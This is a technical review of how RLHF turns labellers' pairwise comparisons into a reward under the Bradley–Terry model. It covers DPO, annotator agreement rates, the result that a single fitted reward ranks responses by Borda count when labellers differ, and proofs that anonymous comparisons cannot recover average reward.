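# Models of the labeller in RLHF: what preference data can and cannot reveal when each person is assumed to have one fixed reward

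## How comparisons become a reward, and what this assumes about people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, mainly the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of what those systems produce. Developers use it when nobody can write code that measures how good an answer is, but people can choose between two answers. These people are called labellers, and many are paid contractors. Developers use the labellers' choices to fit a score, called the reward, that estimates how good a person would find a response. They then train the model to produce responses that score highly.

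To turn choices into a score, the developer needs a labeller model, which is a rule that links what a person values to what they click. Most RLHF work uses the same one, a formula from 1952 that combines three separate assumptions about people. Writers often treat these as a single assumption because they all appear in one short formula.

### From choices to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that later work treats as standard. To make InstructGPT, an early language model built to follow instructions, they started from GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it to imitate example answers that contractors had written. RLHF itself then took three steps.

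The first step was to collect comparisons, each of which is one labeller's choice between two responses to the same prompt. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, across about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons.

Next they fitted a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They took the language model they already had, removed its last layer, and trained it so that its scores predict which response in each pair the labellers preferred.

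Finally they trained the policy, which is the AI model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model from which this step started. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from that starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from the kind of text that labellers saw, and its scores mean little elsewhere. Without it, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from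 Human Feedback*, language models often drift into nonsense.

The method worked well enough that labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### The formula in the middle

The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a labeller picks response A over response B:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

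Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap can also be calculated from the choices. If labellers choose A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, and the gap is the natural logarithm of those odds, $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

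Training the reward model means running it backwards on a large scale. For each comparison, with $y_w$ the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller passed over, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. Suppose the current gap between A and B is 1. A label for A then costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. If many labellers judge this one pair and a share $p$ of them picks A, the average loss is smallest when $\sigma$ of the gap equals $p$. So the fit converts a frequency into an intensity. Seventy-five votes out of a hundred become a gap of 1.10, whether the other twenty-five people misread the question, wanted something else or were nearly indifferent.

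The votes fix only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice, so the score of a poem can't be compared with the score of a tax answer. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The unit is also a convention, since a gap of 1 means only that the higher-scoring response is predicted to be chosen 73% of the time. A more careful labeller with the same values would produce larger gaps, so some researchers use a rationality coefficient, a multiplier for how reliably each labeller picks the better option.

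Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution to the penalised objective above. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

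$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The developer puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no sampling loop. DPO still has a reward, implicit in the policy's probabilities, and makes the same assumptions about labellers.

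The exponential also makes the best policy sensitive to the choice of $\beta$. If the starting model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy at $\beta=1$ favours the higher-reward response 73% to 27%, exactly the split among the labels. At $\beta=0.1$ it favours that response by about 22,000 to 1, so a modest majority among labellers can become a near certainty in the trained model's output.

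### Three assumptions in one formula

A less committed version of the formula would carry more labels on its symbols. Labeller $i$, on occasion $t$, would choose by a personal reward $r_{i,t}$, and some function $F_i$, perhaps different for each person, would turn reward gaps into choice probabilities. Getting from there to Bradley–Terry takes three deletions:

- Drop the $t$. Each labeller then has one fixed reward, the same on Monday morning and after two hundred comparisons, and the same whichever response comes first on the screen.
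- Drop the $i$ from the reward. All labellers then share that reward, and a terse engineer and a chatty novelist want the same answer to the same prompt.
- Replace every $F_i$ with $\sigma$ and draw each choice independently. Labellers then depart from their reward only through logistic noise, which produces errors often when two responses are close and almost never when they are far apart.

The standard labeller model combines these assumptions, but any one can fail while the others hold. People with stable tastes can still disagree with each other. People with identical tastes can all drift in the same way as they tire. Even if people share one fixed reward, their errors can follow a pattern that no logistic curve fits.

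*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the method, modified the plain formula in its experiments to include a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. The reason was that people slip at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the right choice is. This change caps the predicted probability of a choice at 95%, whereas the plain formula lets it approach 100%. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from one ranking are strongly correlated. When they shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing each ranking as a unit.

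Logistic noise also means that the choice rates for two pairs can determine the rate for a third. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time, because the reward gaps add. Real choices could easily violate this, and the violation would be visible in a dataset with enough repeated pairs.

When all three assumptions hold and enough comparisons link the responses to a prompt, the fit recovers every difference in reward between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that fitting a linear reward is a logistic regression on feature differences. They also caution that only differences in reward, not levels, are identifiable, meaning recoverable from unlimited data of this kind. The differences are enough to train a policy because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two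 rewards that differ only by a shift per prompt lead to the same best policy.

### Where the assumptions came from

The idea that choices reveal values is much older than machine learning. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert starts its history with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which told readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham proposed to weigh everything in life this way, and Frank Ramsey quantified the idea in 1931. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising a utility, the economists' word for a reward. Economists built revealed preference theory on the same idea, inferring what people want from what they choose. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to that theory. Some economists criticised the theory, including Amartya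 Sen, whose 1973 paper Lambert cites for the difference between choosing something and judging it better.

The utility theorem applies to one agent at a time, so it does not justify pooling many people's choices and fitting a single function to them.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for estimating scores from paired comparisons in 1952. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The analogy is helpful but a little misleading, because in RLHF a person picks the winner instead of a game deciding it, and the formula has no variable for who that person is.

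The assumption that labellers share one reward hardly mattered in 2017. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the goal, then compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds per pair. People probably agree on which clip looks more like a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) then applied the method to text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were using it on anything a customer might type, including controversial topics, with almost the same labeller model as in 2017.

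Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the premises RLHF inherited, including "Any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured." They also note that reinforcement learning was developed for control problems, where the same situation always returns the same reward, whereas people's preferences keep changing.

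### The charge of double misspecification

The most widely framed version of this criticism comes from Casper and colleagues. They write the usual picture of feedback as

$$y_i=f(\mathcal{H},x_i,\epsilon_i)$$

where this time $x_i$ is the example under judgment, $y_i$ is the feedback on it, $\mathcal{H}$ is a human and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. There is one $\mathcal{H}$, and it has no subscript. Everything that varies between people, or within a person from day to day, has to go into $\epsilon$.

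"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" calls reward modelling a "doubly-misspecified problem". A model is misspecified when the process that produced the data does not satisfy its assumptions. The first problem is that one person's values are hard to capture in any reward function, since they depend on context and change over time. The second is that one reward function cannot represent a varied society, so when people differ, the majority wins. The paper classes both problems as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. That seems too strong for the second problem, because the same paper lists several algorithms that model labellers individually, and most of those keep the rest of the pipeline. The paper does concede that the line between fundamental and tractable problems is soft.

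In their example, evaluators always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fit gives it the higher reward, although B's average value is 4. The fitted reward here is closer to a win rate, the Borda count of voting theory, than to an average of how much people value each option.

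As evidence that labellers differ, Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from work published between 2020 and 2022. Chance agreement would be 50%. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the lowest rate, about 63% between researchers and crowdworkers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports how often the researchers agreed with each other, which was about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to 95% after they discussed a pair, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from things one of them had missed.

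Ouyang and colleagues also provide the best evidence for a shared reward. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below the 72.4% for labellers in the training set. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the screening had favoured people who agreed with the researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how well a shared reward would fit the public.

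### Newer agreement figures

Later measurements do not climb steadily. They depend mostly on what the labellers have to judge.

Agreement between raters is highest when answers can be checked. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, expert raters gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time on criteria such as whether a computed value was right. These verdicts are not comparisons, and the criteria leave little room for taste. For comparisons, *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement between human annotators, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where people judged how AI agents handle private information, reports 78.1%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, agreement was 56.0%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

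Labellers still disagree when they have more expertise and more time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. They agreed 71% of the time, and haste is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement.

The wording of the question also affects agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. A plausible explanation is that the single question also made each labeller weigh helpfulness against safety, and that they weighed them differently.

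Some published agreement figures are much higher than these, usually because the data was filtered. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement before and after filtering, using a weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The raw labels scored 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each task, and dropping tasks where even those three were far apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Removing tasks whose average came out at no preference raised it to 0.878. This filtering is sensible for training a reward model under the standard assumptions, but it also removes the cases that could show those assumptions to be wrong.

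Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined unfiltered labels from two datasets. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons with four labels each, and on 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers read, most disagreements were over things like length, formatting or a prompt with two fair readings. Outright errors contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on a MultiPref item gave different labels 50.1% of the time, with ties as a possible answer. On the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, so the reward for those items depends on which group the developer hired.

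An agreement rate alone doesn't show which assumption has failed. Labellers with identical values who each pick the better response 84% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on about 73% of comparisons. Labellers who never make errors will agree at the same rate if 84% of them prefer response A and 16% prefer response B. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same people to repeat the comparison. They would contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict each other if the disagreement were all noise, and never if it were all difference in taste.

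Few datasets include that check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time, or 58.6% where they had first called one response only slightly better. The study is tiny, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people disagree only because they have firm, differing tastes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some labels record no preference.

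### Human comparisons in 2026

Rewards now also come from two sources other than human choices. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one, so no model of the labeller is involved. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. The exact balance between these sources and human labels at the leading laboratories is unknown, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same book. He reports that professional workforces currently generate the datasets for the most popular models, and that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because a single small contract can cost about $500,000.

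Human comparisons are still used mainly where nobody can verify an answer. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and creativity no program can check. They collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data even though they had the strongest models.

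People also increasingly steer and check AI labellers. *PrivacyAlign* collected 3,516 human annotations for a new kind of task and found that AI judges did better when given those annotations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human-verified labels to guide annotation by language models, and the guided labels matched human labels more often than unguided ones did. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, language models supplied the preference labels and four people audited 100 pairs. The people reached consensus on 62% of the pairs where the AI judges were unanimous and 38% of the pairs where the AI judges split.

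Using AI feedback does not remove these assumptions, because the labels usually go into the same kind of loss, and AI judges have biases of their own. AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but high agreement does not rule out a shared bias. When Jha ran three open-weight AI judges on MultiPref, all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. They also changed their choice on 24% to 45% of items when he swapped the order of the responses. He suspects that the judges learned their bias towards the crowdworkers from crowdworkers' labels in their training data, but he could not test this.

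## What a single reward learns when labellers differ

When labellers want different things, the Bradley–Terry fit still returns a single reward for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this reward ranks responses by how often they win comparisons. This ranking can differ a lot from one based on how much people value the responses on average.

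### Hidden context

Their analysis starts from hidden context, which means anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Let $z$ stand for the hidden context and $u(a,z)$ for the reward of response $a$ in that context. The developer never sees $z$. For each pair of responses, even unlimited data reveal only a choice rate averaged over it:

$$p(a,b)=\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big]$$

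with a tie counting as half a win. The formula has no separate noise term, because a labeller's random errors can be part of $z$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe four cases. In partial observability, the labeller knows something the reward model isn't given, such as the date, which matters if people want different answers in different months. With multiple objectives, a developer pools labels given under different instructions. A population with diverse preferences is the most obvious case, since the choice depends on who the labeller is and the reward model has no input for that. The fourth case is irrational or noisy choice. A labeller may misjudge each response by a random amount, and if those amounts follow a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.

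The mathematics is the same in all four cases, but the developer's target should differ. If labellers have different tastes, an average over those tastes is a reasonable target. If they make mistakes, the developer would rather learn the reward without them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the multiple-objectives case on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With the original labels, a reward model could predict from the prompt which objective applied, because most of the harmlessness comparisons used prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite one. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the mixed labels scored the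 harmful response above the safe one in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels. However, the harmlessness model's accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.

### The Borda count theorem

The Borda count of a response is the average chance that it beats another response drawn from the comparison set:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

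where $n$ is the number of responses and a response counts as beating itself half the time. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. In his version, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that the voter places lower.

The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally common, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. Under those conditions, response $a$ gets a higher fitted reward than response $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

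The proof is short. Training stops when no small change to any score would lower the loss. For the score $\hat u(a)$ this gives

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets, counting one comparison against each rival in both cases. If $a$ won more often than predicted, raising its score would reduce the loss, so the two sides must be equal when the loss is at its minimum.

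Now suppose $\hat u(a)>\hat u(b)$. Against any third response $c$, the model predicts more wins for $a$ than for $b$, because $\sigma$ is increasing. It also predicts that $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time. The predicted total is therefore higher for $a$ than for $b$. Since predicted and actual totals match, $a$ also has the higher actual total, and so the higher Borda count. If the two scores are equal, the totals are equal by the same argument.

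The proof doesn't depend on why the labellers chose as they did, so the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count even when the standard labeller model is wrong. When the model is right, the shared reward gives the same order and the theorem isn't needed. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO also ranks by Borda count, so skipping the separate reward model does not help.

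Real training meets the conditions only roughly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, notes that a developer has a sparse sample of comparisons and a reward model that must generalise across prompts, and that both obscure the underlying voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. This is compatible with the Borda result, because if every pair has one label and the labels form a consistent order, the response that wins all its comparisons also has the highest Borda count.

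Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a small simulation, in which each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its reward is $a$. From 0.8 upwards, its reward is either $2a$ or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still $a$. The response with the highest average reward is therefore 1. The responses with the highest Borda count are those just below 0.8, which win about 90% of the time, while the divisive ones above 0.8 win about half. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count.

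Fitting a single reward in effect combines the labellers' choices by Borda count, so the reward inherits the weaknesses of that voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention that voters under Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences. A labeller who wants response A to win, and sees B as its main rival, can vote against B even when they think the other response is worse. Most labellers see too few of the comparisons on any one prompt to change the result much this way, but an organised group might.

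### How strength of feeling gets lost

When labellers choose without noise, a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across labellers. Its percentile for one labeller is the share of responses that person values less, with ties counting half. A percentile can't exceed 1 however much the labeller cares, which is why strong preferences carry so little weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, while the other 20% learn from it how to pay for college. The paper does not put numbers on these rewards, but the following would fit the story:

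| | Mention the grant | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to the 80% | −1 | 0 |
| Reward to the 20% | 20 | 0 |
| Average reward | 3.2 | 0 |
| Share of comparisons won | 20% | 80% |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Mentioning the grant has a much higher average reward than leaving it out, but its fitted reward is 1.39 lower. If the starting model is equally likely to do either, then at $\beta=0.1$ the best policy leaves the grant out about a million times for each time it mentions it. Changing the 20 in the table to 2,000 would not change any of the labels.

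Logistic noise complicates this. Suppose each customer chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the rewards in the table. High-income customers then pick the mention 27% of the time and low-income customers nearly always do, so it wins 41.5% of comparisons and still loses overall. But if the nuisance were only 0.3 instead of 1, the high-income majority would be close to indifferent and choose almost at random. The minority's preference would then decide the result, and the mention would win 54% of comparisons. The mention wins a majority when the nuisance is below about 0.51. So noisy choices carry some information about strength of feeling, but only while the gaps in reward are small. Beyond a gap of about 3, the logistic curve is nearly flat, so a gap of 20 produces almost the same choices as a gap of 2,000.

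Noise also changes the result of the previous section's example, where option A gives a sure reward of 1 and option B gives a 40% chance of 10. With logistic noise on those rewards, B wins 56% of comparisons instead of losing. A wins again if labellers are more careful, with a rationality coefficient above about 1.61. Collecting more reliable labels can therefore make the fitted ranking worse.

The source of the hidden context also matters in that example. Labellers valued B at 0 only when they overlooked its merits, so its true average may be 10 rather than 4, and the right remedy is to help people notice what they missed.

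A small minority can lose badly even when labellers choose with logistic noise. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people value one response at 1 and another at 0.5. The other 10% find the first response offensive and value it at −10, but still value the second at 0.5. The first response wins 56% of comparisons, even though its average reward is −0.1 and the second's is 0.5.

With two responses, a single fitted reward follows the majority, but with three it can rank them differently from their average rewards even when every majority agrees with the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with responses $a$, $b$ and $c$. Response $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, $b$ is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Each majority prefers the response with the higher average, since 60% of people prefer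 $a$ to each of the others and 90% prefer $b$ to $c$. But the fitted reward ranks $b$ first because $b$ has a Borda count of 0.60 and $a$ only 0.57. The large majority for $b$ over $c$ outweighs its narrow loss to $a$.

Shirali and colleagues give another example, with summaries of three lengths, logistic noise and three equally large groups:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
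| Group that wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group that mildly prefers the middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but ranks first. It beats the short one 73% of the time among people who want detail and among those who prefer medium length, and 5% of the time among those who want brevity, or 50.3% overall. By symmetry, it does equally well against the long one.

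Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion. The effect is slight with these numbers, since the fitted reward of the medium summary is only about 0.013 higher than that of the others. Starting from equal probabilities, a policy trained on the fitted reward at $\beta=0.1$ would write medium summaries about 1.14 times as often as short ones. If it were trained on the average reward instead, it would write short ones about 28 times as often as medium ones. The greater problem is that the strong preferences of two-thirds of the labellers barely affect the fitted reward. If the labellers made no errors, the medium summary would win two-thirds of its comparisons, and the reversal would be large.

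### The choice of comparisons changes the ranking

Borda count measures success against the other responses in the dataset, so it depends on what those are. Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive it can be with three responses and two equally large groups, again with logistic noise:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to one half of labellers | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward to the other half | 3 | 9 | 4 |
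| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

C is nobody's favourite. The labellers are almost evenly split between A and B, with B winning 50.2% of the time. But A beats C 57.5% of the time, while B beats C only 52.0% of the time, so extra comparisons with C help A more than B. If A and B have equal shares of the sampled responses, the option with the higher Borda count changes from B to A when C's share rises above about 3.7%. Collecting more labels would not prevent this change.

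Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't matter if some Bradley–Terry model matches every rate exactly. Otherwise, they determine which pairs the trained model gets wrong.

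The example above needs such a compromise. From the two win rates against C, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A beats B about 55.5% of the time, but the real figure is 49.8%. The mixed population departs from the formula even though each half follows it perfectly. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several.

The ranking also depends on how reliable the labellers are, and this is another case where noisier labels improve it. If A, B and C are equally common in the data, A comes first. When Shirali and colleagues made the labels noisier by halving the rationality coefficient, B came first, which is the correct order by average reward.

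Adding a response can have the same effect as resampling. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that the data contain only A and B, and B has both the higher average and the higher Borda count. If we add a third response that both groups value at 2, and all three are equally common, A has the higher Borda count, 0.62 to B's 0.55, even though the new response is nobody's favourite. In RLHF the responses usually come from language models, so changing the model could reverse a ranking even if what people want stays the same.

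To see whether this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who named neither party or declined to answer (7%). They estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it, then ranked the answers by average reward and by Borda count. Average reward put "not at all likely" first. When all answers were sampled equally often, Borda count put "not too likely" first, though it was every group's second or third choice. Moving a fifth of the sampling weight between answers changed which one Borda count put first.

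That question was chosen because it showed the problem, so how often the problem occurs in other questions matters more. Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, some change in how often each answer appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough to change it.

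This shows that real opinions are sometimes spread out in the way the problem requires. It is weaker evidence about chatbot data, because Pew's respondents described themselves rather than comparing two responses, and the method for estimating rewards treats all disagreement within a party as noise.

### When the standard labeller model is harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the standard fit ranks responses exactly as average reward does if the effects of the hidden context are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution. The effect on a response is its reward in a given context minus its average reward. They also assume that the distribution meets a mild condition, which the normal and uniform distributions satisfy.

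The reasoning again uses the Borda count. Suppose response $a$ has a higher average than response $b$. Against any third response, luck affects both in the same way, so $a$ wins at least as often as $b$ does. When $a$ and $b$ are compared directly, luck is equally likely to help either, so $a$ wins more than half the time. The Borda count of $a$ must therefore be higher.

People who share the same values and misjudge every response to about the same degree would satisfy this condition. Their errors need not follow a logistic formula, so the standard method works in more cases than its assumptions suggest. The condition fails when some responses divide people more than others do. For example, a response that mentions the Pell Grant has a much wider spread than one that omits it, because the mention affects students very differently while the omission affects nobody. The condition probably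 also fails for political questions and requests that might be dangerous, but it may hold when people disagree over which of two correct explanations is clearer.

Large differences between people may also be less common than the examples suggest. Shirali and colleagues found that Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking on most of the Pew questions, possibly because the party groups had answered similarly. They also trained reward models based on the open language model Llama-3-8B, using labels from three simulated types of labeller who liked long, short and medium-length text. The standard fit ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as average reward. A training method that used labels from every type raised this to 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%, so most of its errors in this test came from something other than the mixing of labellers.

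Some people may also doubt that average reward is the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Favouring broad acceptability over strong support sounds like a sensible policy for a product with millions of users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes Borda count this way, which is a little generous, since the response that 10% of people found offensive also won on Borda count.

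Averaging different people's rewards requires a common scale, which is a problem because more consistent labellers produce larger gaps between inferred rewards. An average could therefore give a decisive person with mild tastes as much weight as a hesitant person with strong ones.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the fitted reward as that of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's comparisons. They bound how much average reward a policy can lose by serving that user. Researchers have not settled how worrying this is. Haghtalab is also an author of a 2026 paper whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" (cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, 2026).

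### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a developer who does want average reward cannot, in general, get it from the same data by using a better algorithm. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. If people choose without noise, B wins half its comparisons with A in both populations. Because the data are identical, any algorithm must give the same answer for both populations and be wrong about at least one.

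This proof assumes noise-free choice. With logistic noise, B would win 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second, so the developer could tell them apart. But even with noise, the developer cannot distinguish some other pairs of populations. In the Pell Grant example, the two options tie when the nuisance is 0.51, and the average reward of mentioning the grant is then about 3.6. If everyone's reward had the opposite sign, 80% of people would mildly want the information and 20% would strongly object to it. The options would still tie, but the average would be about −3.6.

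Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any continuous rule for turning rewards into choices. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by 100, and add indifferent people until the original members are 1% of the total. The average rewards don't change, but 99% of the labels are now coin flips. Larger multipliers bring the labels arbitrarily close to pure chance, whichever response has the highest average reward. With a dataset of fixed size, no algorithm is guaranteed to beat guessing for every such population.

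Dilution uses enormous rewards, but the problem remains when rewards are limited. Gölz and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is not enough to find the response with the best average reward, even when every reward is between 0 and 1. Their result therefore holds even if, as a sceptic could argue, nobody cares a million times more than usual about a chatbot's answer.

The difficulty comes from the shape of the logistic curve. If the chance of choosing A rose in a straight line with A's advantage, the overall win rate would reveal the average advantage. Because the line is curved, one person's large advantage can offset several people's small disadvantages in the average but not in the votes. In the notation of *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026), a developer who collects one comparison from each person learns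 $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\beta L)]$ but wants to know $\mathbb{E}[L]$, where $L$ is a person's reward for A minus their reward for B, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ here is the rationality coefficient. A's win rate can be below one half even when the average of $L$ is positive.

Choosing different comparisons does not solve this either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rewards that are linear in a response's features. When labels are anonymous, the developer cannot make the fitted reward match a chosen average of the population's rewards by changing which comparisons people see. If the developer can weight labels by the individual who gave them, they can obtain any weighted average of those rewards.

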